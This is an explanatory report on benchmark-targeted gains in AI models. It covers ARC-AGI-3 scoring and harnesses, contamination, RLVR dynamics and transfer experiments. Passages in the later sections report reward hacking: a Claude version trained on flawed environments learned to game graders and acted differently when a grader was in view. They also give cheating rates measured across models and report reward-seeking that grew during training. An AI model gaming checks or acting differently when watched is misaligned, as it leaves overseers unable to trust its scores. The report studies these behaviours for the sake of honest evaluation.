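# Held-out transfer suites as a check on benchmark-targeted gains in frontier AI models

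## What is a held-out transfer suite, and what is it meant to detect?

A held-out transfer suite is a set of test tasks that resemble those in an AI benchmark but were not used to train the model being tested. Evaluators use it to measure how much of the model's improvement on the benchmark carries over to new tasks of the same kind.

A benchmark is a test with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method. Benchmarks have steered AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces a long slump in funding partly to a 1987 speech benchmark, on which the leading AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods. It traces the deep-learning boom to a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012.

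A benchmark score matters mainly as a sign of how a model will do on tasks it has not seen, and it can be misleading. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, tested several solvers on both its published puzzles and a hidden set. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that icecuber, a program that had won a 2020 competition, solved 39% of the public puzzles and 17% of the hidden ones, while an entry by Ryan Greenblatt solved 42% and 43%. ARC Prize rates the hidden puzzles as harder, which may explain some of icecuber's drop, but Greenblatt's entry did not drop on the same two sets. Anyone who saw only the public scores would have thought the two solvers were about equally good.

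Current training methods make the inference less reliable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as a sum, code with tests, or a game with a winning position. Training then reinforces whatever the model did on the attempts that passed. Benchmark tasks are nearly always checkable, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy pointed out in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, so a laboratory can create practice tasks that closely resemble them.

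### The three parts of a gain

Suppose a new model scores 30 points higher than its predecessor on a target benchmark, the prominent test on which its maker reports the gain. The model may have become more capable in general. It may have improved only at the genre, the family of tasks that share the benchmark's format and require similar skills, just as practicing grid puzzles makes a person faster at them but no better at unrelated work. Or its training and tooling may fit this one test in ways that don't help elsewhere, which is a benchmark-targeted gain. The invented figures below illustrate each case on three kinds of test.

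| Where the 30 points came from | Target benchmark | Held-out suite, same genre | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability only | +30 | +30 | +30 |
| Skill at the genre only | +30 | +30 | 0 |
| Fit to the one benchmark only | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 points of each | +30 | +20 | +10 |

Real gains probably look most like the bottom row. In that row, the 10-point difference between the first two columns is the fit, and the 10-point difference between the last two is the genre skill. A held-out suite alone cannot separate general capability from genre skill, because both raise its score by the same amount, so the column of unrelated tasks is needed to tell them apart.

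The subtraction assumes that all three tests are equally hard and equally sensitive to improvement, which is never quite true of real tests. Where to draw the boundary of a genre is also a matter of choice. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a suite of grid puzzles in which the player draws a path to a known goal while working out hidden rules about which paths count. These puzzles may or may not belong to the same genre as games that also hide the goal. If a model improves on the hidden-goal games but not on the path puzzles, its training may have fitted one benchmark, or it may have learned a real skill that doesn't extend to path-drawing. Ning and colleagues partly address this problem by testing both new combinations of rules that the model met in training and rules built from elements it never met. They also note that "held-out" covers only their own reinforcement learning.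 Some of the rules come from a 2016 video game, and a model may well have read about them in its earlier training on text.

### ARC-AGI-3, its test sets and its harnesses

The current argument centres on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small game-like environments that the ARC Prize Foundation released in early 2026. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the keys do and what counts as winning, and then win a series of levels that build on one another. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two untrained members of the public solved each environment. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.5% at release. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated the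 benchmark.

The score is relative human action efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), and it rewards economy of moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the calculation. If a typical person needed *h* actions to finish a level on first sight, and the model needed *a*, the model's score for that level is

$$\min\left(\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right)$$

and zero if it never finishes. With a human figure of 10, a model that takes 20 actions gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. The "typical person" is the upper-median finisher on that level: third place out of four, or third out of five. ARC Prize had first used the second-best player, and changed the rule because one lucky run could set the bar. (The equation printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper has the cap inside the square,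 which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the accompanying text gives 115% as the ceiling.)

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so in a five-level game the last level counts for a third of the total and the first for a fifteenth. The game score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the model completed. If a model matches the human figure on levels one to three, needs twice as many actions on level four, and never solves level five, it earns (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

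ARC Prize divides the 135 environments by who can see them. Anyone can see the 25 public ones. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning ARC Prize has not published them but must send them through the developer's interface to test a commercial model. The companies agree to retain no data, but ARC Prize acknowledges in its testing policy that some leakage over time is possible. The remaining 55 are private, and ARC Prize gives only a few trusted parties access to them.

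ARC Prize watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of overfitting. The gap is only a rough indicator because the sets differ in difficulty, and it is unclear which is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier, but the current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set.

Hidden environments of this kind still belong to the target benchmark and share its designers and style. A held-out transfer suite consists of new tasks from outside that benchmark. Researchers outside ARC Prize cannot run the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, so *Continual-ARC* (2026) used AI agents to write 28 new games on ARC Prize's engine. The project kept 25 and held out ten of those.

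Any comparison between two such sets also has to use the same harness, which is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. Changing the harness can greatly change the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. The same model scored 38.3% under a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised older material. ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses, as it explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is minimal and the same for every company, while the Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features each company designed for its own model.

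### Contamination, and targeting without it

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in training data. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a similar definition. It counts training on the test portion of a dataset, even if the items have been altered, but not training on other material from the same domain. *Task Contamination* (2023) used the word more broadly, for any training examples of the task being tested. One of its comparisons used a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and included two models fine-tuned from LLaMA. Alpaca, whose fine-tuning data held no examples of that task, beat LLaMA by 3.1 points, while Vicuna, whose data held 33, beat it by 10.6. This is weak evidence about cause, because the two models differ in far more than those 33 examples. Training on examples of the task is still a sound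 concern, and it deserves its own name because the methods that detect copied items do not detect it.

Those methods search the training data for test items. A common one slides a window of 13 consecutive words or word fragments along each test item and looks for the same run in the training data. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes such a search over about six million examples. It treats a hit only as a candidate for closer inspection, because two texts can share 13 words when both contain a stock instruction or the same formula. A search can also miss a leak. String matching does not catch paraphrases, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its literature review, or training sets derived from a benchmark without copying it. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) cites work in which even translated test items raised scores. *Scaling Agentic Data for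 Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more careful search, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items and looked for exact overlaps, near-duplicates and similarity of meaning.

But even a perfect search for copies would find nothing if the laboratory never had the test items. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how targeting could work in that case. A model invents new tasks in the style of the benchmark and tries to solve them. A program checks the solutions, the developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and the cycle repeats. After millions of tasks, the practice material covers the style so densely that little in the hidden set is unfamiliar. In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues likewise argue that standard decontamination mainly finds duplicates and near-duplicates, and misses "benchmaxxing",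 slang for driving up benchmark scores for their own sake.

Practice with the format can help even when the puzzles themselves are new. ARC-AGI-3 games open with an easy tutorial level, never use letters or digits, and combine in later levels what earlier levels introduced. A player who knows this can rule out many hypotheses before making a move. The older ARC benchmarks, which show a model grids of bare integers, provide some direct evidence of such familiarity. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Those are ARC's own colour codes, and the prompt mentioned neither colours nor ARC. They conclude that ARC material was well represented in the model's training, by accident or by design, and that this helps models solve the puzzles by an amount they cannot measure. Some familiarity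 is unsurprising, since ARC's training puzzles are public. The colour codes are good evidence of it, but they don't show how much it raises scores.

A harness can also be fitted to a benchmark, even if the model doesn't change. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public ARC-AGI-3 games, then tested the harnesses on public games the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. OpenAI's two settings are different because the company uses them in its ordinary products and did not design them for grid games.

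A held-out suite measures how widely a gain generalizes, but it is a poor guide to whether the developer was targeting the benchmark. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls any special preparation for its style of game "domain-specific overfitting", including training on synthetic lookalikes, and the foundation tries to discount all of it. Yet if the lookalikes are varied enough, the model may get better at hidden-rule games in general. Its score on a held-out suite will then rise too, and the gain belongs in the second row of the table above.

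### Hollow gains or narrow skill

Karpathy, who is more critical, says he lost trust in benchmarks during 2025. He describes teams at AI labs building training environments around the narrow range of tasks that benchmarks cover, so that models improve sharply on just those tasks. "Training on the test set is a new art form," he wrote. On this view, a model could top every benchmark and still be well short of general intelligence, and no one could tell from its scores.

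One counterargument is that targeting a benchmark can still produce a useful skill, even if it is narrow. The ARC Prize Foundation, which has good reason to dislike targeting, grants that better harnesses are economically valuable even when they show no progress towards general intelligence, and that the best ideas tend to be built into the models later. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as an outside technique and became part of OpenAI's own systems. There is also some evidence that practice on one type of task can improve performance on others. After Ning and colleagues trained a mid-sized model on their path puzzles, it gained an average of 4.1 points across four outside tests of discovery, although a smaller model given the same training did not improve. ARC Prize sees meaningful progress towards generalisation in GPT-6 Astra, on games with a tightly bounded format and closed-ended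 goals. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, also found the result impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key unknown is how robust the ability is, and he expects it to be strongest where a program can check the answers.

Part of this disagreement comes from people using the score for different purposes. A firm that needs software written has little reason to mind if a model's gains are limited to software, but someone who treats a puzzle score as evidence of general intelligence should mind a great deal. The rest of the disagreement can be tested. Hollow gains should disappear on new games of the same genre, while narrow skill should carry over to those games and fade on less similar tasks.

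## How can reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raise one score and not others?

RLVR can raise a benchmark score in several ways, and some of them do little for performance elsewhere.

### One training step

At each step the model writes several answers to every task in a batch. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used batches of 128 tasks and had the model write eight answers to each. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, then compares each answer with the others written for the same task. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write it as

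$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer *i*, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

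$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} \hat{A}_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y_i$ to task $x$. The two correct answers become more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. Developers usually also limit how far a single batch can shift these probabilities.

How strongly training reinforces a correct answer depends on how often the model succeeds. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.65; if seven are correct, each of them has an advantage of about 0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task. RLVR therefore improves the model mainly through tasks it can already solve some of the time.

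Training also applies the same advantage to every word of an answer. When the advantage is positive, the step that solved the problem becomes more likely, but so do the answer's layout, any needless digression and any lucky guess.

### What the training tasks cover

Training maximises the average reward over the training tasks, so performance on other tasks improves only if those tasks call for behaviour that training strengthened. The choice of training tasks therefore strongly affects which scores rise, and developers make that choice partly for convenience.

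The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that a task needs to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that developers can run huge numbers of attempts on identical copies of it. Software is ideal because a thousand agents can each work on their own copy of the same project. Online shopping is easy to check, since the item was either ordered or not, but a retailer would soon block a thousand bots going through its checkout. Developers can build imitation websites instead, but that takes a lot of labour. The essay gives this as one reason models have improved more slowly at using computers than at writing code.

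Small grid games suit large-scale reinforcement learning because they need little compute, restart from the same state and score wins automatically. A laboratory could therefore train a model on hidden-rule games at a scale that is out of reach for a task like learning an unfamiliar office system, even though both involve working out what the controls do. A large gain on the games would then be weak evidence of improvement on the office system.

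### Format, interface and familiar patterns

Training reinforces whole answers, so habits that merely accompany success can spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simplified experiment in which researchers labelled each possible answer as having or lacking a trait. Reward depended on a hidden measure of the answer's quality, and the researchers varied how strongly the trait correlated with it. During training, traits became more common if they correlated with reward and rarer if they correlated with failure. The changes closely followed the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. A trait that appeared in none of the answers could not spread, even if it would have been useful.

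The eight-answer example works the same way. Suppose both correct answers and two of the wrong ones began with a list of the available controls. The pushes on that habit add up to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about +2.3, so the habit becomes more common. If one correct answer and three wrong ones had begun with the list, the pushes would cancel, because the habit would be equally common among correct and wrong answers.

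Some of these habits are useful only in a particular format. For instance, treating the first level as a tutorial helps on any ARC-AGI-3 game but may be useless on a game with other conventions, where an expectation about the rules may even hurt performance.

Something like this happened when earlier models played ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize staff wrote down the correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding agents to compare it with the model's reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. Both models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 played one game as if it were Breakout, when the task was to work out key combinations. In another, the player has to turn a container and dip it to reproduce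 a target pattern, but GPT-5.5 treated the game as a sand simulation or a colour-flooding puzzle. The model built a theory of the whole game from a slight visual resemblance, then used its moves to test things the game didn't contain.

In the most common failure, the models saw what a key did but didn't work out what it was for. Within six moves of the container game, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key rotated the container and another applied paint, yet it never combined the two into a plan. Opus was quick to commit to a false theory, while GPT-5.5 was slow to commit to any. In a game of mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirroring but kept returning to ideas from Tetris, Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi.

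It is hard to say how much of this came from reinforcement learning. A model would have read about games as famous as Tetris and Breakout long before any RLVR. The reasoning records also can't prove that a bad analogy caused a failure, since a model with no idea of the rules might mention Tetris for lack of a better guess. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize analysed separate runs in which it prompted the model to explain itself, which may have changed how the model played.

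### Passing the check

A program that checks only the outcome cannot detect whether the model understood the task. In one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, which involved matching shapes and pushing them, and the model clicked on one target after another and never recovered. This was a test, but if it had been RLVR with a separate reward for each level, training would have reinforced the false theory along with the winning moves from the first level.

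A model can also learn to exploit flaws in the checker, which researchers call reward hacking. In software, it may make the tests pass without fixing the program. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. The model learned to game its graders on graded tasks in general. On ungraded tasks, it behaved about as well as the ordinary model until the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view.

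This habit spread well beyond the model's training tasks, to others where it could detect signs of a grader. If a held-out suite has a weak checker like the target benchmark's, a model may therefore cheat on both, and the gain will seem to carry over.

The leading models now cheat less often. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security startup Gray Swan, which tested models on 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, while several models from other companies cheated at rates of 10% or more. These rates can't be converted into benchmark points, because some benchmarks are easier to cheat on than others.

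### Greater reliability or new abilities

A score can also rise because a model more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers study this by comparing pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example with two problems.

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
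|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has nearly tripled the usual score, yet the model can no longer solve problem B at all.

Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, which started an ongoing dispute. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with the same models after RLVR, on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the mathematics test Minerva, the largest base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. Yue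 and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes good reasoning easier to draw out of a model but doesn't create new kinds of reasoning.

A model given many attempts at an AIME problem could guess the answer. Answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

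Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading some of the reasoning themselves. Of 25 very hard grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one properly reasoned solution. The same was true of five out of six of the hardest AIME problems, excluding one unclear case. Their results on code show the same pattern, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. So guessing doesn't explain the whole pattern, though it could well explain part of it on AIME, where they checked only a few problems by hand.

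Other replies changed the training. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found that much longer reinforcement learning can produce strategies that the base model doesn't reach even with extensive sampling. Cai and colleagues gave the model a little help from a stronger teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model could barely solve or just failed to solve, trained it on the teacher's worked solutions, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five settings with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

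Cai and colleagues' result supports part of the original claim, because the new methods came from the teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions can add abilities. The longer training runs are better evidence against a fixed ceiling. Cai's and Yue's groups compared only models far smaller than today's frontier systems, which may also have trained for much longer, so neither result reveals much about where a frontier model's limit lies.

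Both sides of the dispute accept that ordinary RLVR can raise pass@1 a lot without making many more problems solvable, and for benchmark scores this matters more than the dispute itself. ARC-AGI-3 is especially sensitive to such gains because its scoring squares efficiency, so a slow model that already finishes a level can quadruple its score on that level by halving its number of actions. If the model improved through practice on similar games, it may not be as efficient on games of a different design.

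### Selection and training on the test task

Developers use benchmark scores to guide some of their training choices. For example, a team might try a batch of new environments, keep those that raise the score and drop the rest. Over many rounds, the training tasks come to suit the benchmark, even if no test item enters the training data and nobody intends to target it.

Choosing among saved versions of a model has a similar effect. If ten versions have equal ability and each is measured with a random error of about 2 points (one standard deviation), the highest-scoring one will on average score about 3 points above its true level. Running the benchmark again would remove the part of this excess due to chance in the model's answers, but only new questions can reveal the part that comes from a version happening to suit these particular questions.

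In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about an evaluation's tasks during training. This includes adding practice questions in the right format and choosing data by how it affects benchmark scores, as Google did for Gemma's initial training and Meta did for Llama 3's. They object that this distorts comparisons between models, because one may have had far more relevant practice than another, but they don't regard it as cheating.

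To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

in which *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in its initial training, $c_e$ is the point at which models start to beat chance, *r* is the accuracy of random guessing and $\varepsilon$ is noise. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average lead of the newer models at equal computing power. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

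The researchers then gave every model the same preparation: for MMLU, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. As a check, the researchers prepared some of the older models and not others, which produced a gap much like the original one. Giving all the older models further preparation closed that gap.

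Another of their experiments makes memorised test questions an unlikely explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (a set of school questions unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag, newer models had no visible advantage in the usual format, where the model doesn't have to pick a lettered option. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU, the newer models pulled ahead. A model that had memorised the questions should have had an advantage in both formats, so the newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice.

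Their remedy is to give all models the same ample practice before comparing them. This takes a lot of suitable practice material and computing, and it may not cancel the advantage of a developer with better private data. Outsiders usually can't retrain a frontier model this way. The adjusted score also measures how good each model would be after equal preparation, so someone who wants to use a model as it comes may reasonably care more about the unadjusted score.

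Outsiders can run a held-out suite on a model they can't retrain. But the suite doesn't correct for differences in training, so a company that has trained its model on the whole genre of tasks keeps its advantage over one that hasn't.

### When varied training favours general strategies

Enough variety in training should work against narrow gains, because it reinforces tricks that work in only one environment less often. If a laboratory spreads 10,000 training updates evenly over 10 environments, each such trick gets about 1,000 chances of reinforcement, compared with about 10 if it uses 1,000 environments. A strategy that works in all of them, such as testing each control separately before settling on a theory, gets up to 10,000 chances either way.

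Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across environments. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which a general strategy that starts out rare can still prevail if the training is varied enough. The rarer the strategy is at the start, the more variety it needs.

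The strategy in both works is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn it reward. This strategy is general because it can help in any graded environment, but it isn't what a puzzle benchmark is supposed to measure. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that reward-seeking grew in one of OpenAI's models during RLVR. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and didn't find the effect.

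*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes AI laboratories' bet on training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments, in the hope that they learn to make progress on open-ended problems despite errors and ambiguity. Whether this works for hidden-rule games probably depends more on how much the rules of the practice games differ than on how many games there are. A model can win most of a thousand games that share a few mechanics by recognising which mechanic it is facing, but it has more to gain from learning how to experiment if the mechanics keep changing.

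## What do controlled training experiments show about transfer?

Researchers who control a model's training can measure transfer directly by training a copy of the model on chosen tasks, then comparing it with the original on tasks left out of the training. Hardly anyone outside the leading companies can do this with a frontier model, so most published experiments use open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

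### Training on material close to a benchmark

Thankaraj and colleagues studied benchmaxxing by training models of different sizes on synthetic data that resembled a benchmark's questions but contained none of them. For comparison, they also trained models on the test questions themselves. They measured the effect with an Inflation Score, which is the growth in the gap between accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy on a held-out set. In symbols,

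$$\text{Inflation Score} = (B_{\text{aug}} - H_{\text{aug}}) - (B_0 - H_0)$$

where *B* is accuracy on the benchmark, *H* is accuracy on the held-out set, "aug" marks the model trained with the added data and 0 marks the same model trained without it.

Suppose the added data raises benchmark accuracy from 50% to 70% and held-out accuracy from 45% to 52%. The gap between the two grows from 5 points to 18, so the Inflation Score is 13. The other 7 points of the benchmark gain also appear on the held-out test and don't count as inflation.

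A constant difference in difficulty between the two tests cancels out, but the score can still be distorted if one test is less sensitive to improvement. For example, if the held-out questions were so hard that even a better model failed nearly all of them, real progress would look like inflation. A capability-matched held-out set guards against this because it requires the same abilities as the benchmark, so a model that has really improved should gain about as much on both.

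Training on benchmark-like synthetic data could inflate scores as much as training on the test set. The researchers then rewrote GSM8K's grade-school problems as Factory-GSM, which keeps the structure of each solution but changes the setting. The benchmark-targeted models did substantially worse on the rewritten problems, so part of what they had learned was tied to surface details of the originals. Comparing how training examples and test items would each change the model's parameters detected this specialisation better than searching for similar text, though imperfectly. An audit of 46 open-weight models found similar patterns, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers hadn't controlled how those models were trained.

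Training on some of a benchmark's items can also raise scores on the rest. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) took 250 murder mysteries from the reasoning benchmark MuSR and trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on worked solutions to half of them. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66.0% to 87.3%, close to the 87.9% on the mysteries used in training. Rewritten versions of the mysteries worked as well as exact copies. But accuracy barely changed on True Detective, a separate mystery-solving test, going from 28.3% to 27.7%. An evaluator who had kept half of the MuSR mysteries hidden would have seen a 21-point gain on them and had no sign that the gain was limited to that benchmark.

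The effect persisted when rewritten mysteries made up only 5% of 10,000 training examples. Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on the untouched half than a copy trained only on clean data, and two Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points.

The results on the other two benchmarks were less clear. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, training on rewritten versions of half the problems raised accuracy on the other half by about 7 points and accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that the rewritten problems were varied enough to force some generalisation. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, training on exact copies of half the puzzles raised accuracy on the rest by 6.5 points. Training on rewritten puzzles didn't help, and one kind of rewriting lowered accuracy by 8.5 points.

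Olmo 3 was a poor subject for the ZebraLogic test because its reinforcement learning data already contained exact copies of about half the test puzzles, according to the earlier version of *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). The model's score rose only from 28.4% to 32.9% during that training, so even training on exact copies of test puzzles doesn't always raise a score much.

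### New rules of the same kind

The MuSR experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. RLVR lets a model find its own solutions, which might produce broader skills. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) tested this with a library of more than 100 programs that generate checkable puzzles. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on several kinds of task from one category, then tested it on another kind from the same category.

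Accuracy rose in all five categories, by 11.7 points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithmic tasks, 6.3 in arithmetic, 3.3 in games and 2.0 in cognition. Each test had only 50 problems, which the researchers ran three times. A 2-point gain is one extra problem per run, which could easily be chance.

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, examined more closely where such transfer stops. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a function's code and an output, and asked for two different inputs that would produce that output. A simple example is a function that replaces each digit with its remainder after division by five, so that 2 and 7 both become 2. They trained the model on 18 functions and tested it on six others.

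The model scored about 90% on new functions with outputs of the usual length. Its accuracy stayed above 80% when the researchers asked for three to six inputs instead of two. But it fell to 6% when the new functions also changed the length of the string, which none of the training functions did.

The model had a good method, working backwards through the function, which it used in about 85% of its answers on the familiar kind of problem but in less than half on the three hardest variations. In the rest of those answers, it guessed whole strings of digits one after another, often until it reached the length limit.

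Pang and Wang then replaced half the training problems with problems about functions that have exactly one input for each output. The new problems ask for a single answer, so they resemble the test less, and they aren't clearly harder. Even so, a model trained on the mixture worked backwards almost twice as often on the hard variations as the model trained on the original problems, and it solved many more of them. The two models scored about the same on the familiar kind of problem, so testing only on that kind would have missed the difference.

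### The WITNESS training run

In the experiment closest to the ARC-AGI-3 question, Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on their path-drawing puzzles. Training used 22 games and ran for 30 rounds, and the model played every game eight times per round. It earned one point per level and half a point for finishing a game, minus a small penalty each time the harness called the model. It earned nothing for stating the rules correctly.

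The main test used 17 private games with rules absent from training. Ning and colleagues scored it with RHAE-L5, the human-efficiency score over the first five levels of each game. After training, the model's score rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and the number of levels it solved over five runs rose from 67 to 122 out of 1,700. The relative gain is large, but the trained model still failed to complete 93% of the levels.

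Of eight further games, four combined familiar rule elements in new ways and four used unfamiliar elements. Scores rose in both groups. Scores on the games with unfamiliar elements started near zero but ended at about the same level as scores on the other four, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorised particular rules. With four games in each group, though, one or two easy games could strongly affect the comparison. The researchers also used these eight games to choose which saved version of the model to report, so the private games give a fairer estimate of the gain.

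It is less clear whether the model became better at discovering rules. In a separate test on the same eight games, Ning and colleagues gave models the rules in writing. The untrained model's score rose only from 8.0 to 10.1, while the score of a version trained for ten rounds rose from 15.9 to 47.7.

| RHAE-L5 on the eight games | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0 | 10.1 |
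| After ten rounds | 15.9 | 47.7 |

Training therefore added about 8 points when the model had to find the rules and 38 when it was given them. Much of what it learned seems to have been how to plan and follow a path that obeys known rules. This skill is useful and carries over to new games, but people usually value hidden-rule games for a different skill.

The smaller model that failed to improve had 9 billion parameters, and its reward on the training games didn't rise either. Because it learned nothing measurable from the training, its result provides little evidence about whether a skill learned at that size would transfer.

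For four of the training games, the researchers had a second set of boards with the same rules. Gains mostly carried over to these boards. After ten rounds of training on one game, the average number of levels completed rose from 1.2 to 6.4 on the trained boards and from 0.8 to 5.9 on the new ones. The researchers concluded that developers should vary the rules rather than the boards. But more training didn't reliably help. By round 30, the averages for the same game had fallen to 3.8 on the trained boards and 5.0 on the new ones.

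### From puzzles to other subjects

After 20 rounds, the 27-billion-parameter model had gained an average of 4.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2) on four outside benchmarks, none of which uses path puzzles. It gained 4.8 points at deciphering invented codes and 2.3 at choosing experiments that rule out wrong hypotheses, and both intervals exclude zero. It also gained 3.4 points at discovering physical laws and 6.1 at seeking evidence against its own ideas, but the interval for the first just reaches zero and the interval for the second includes it.

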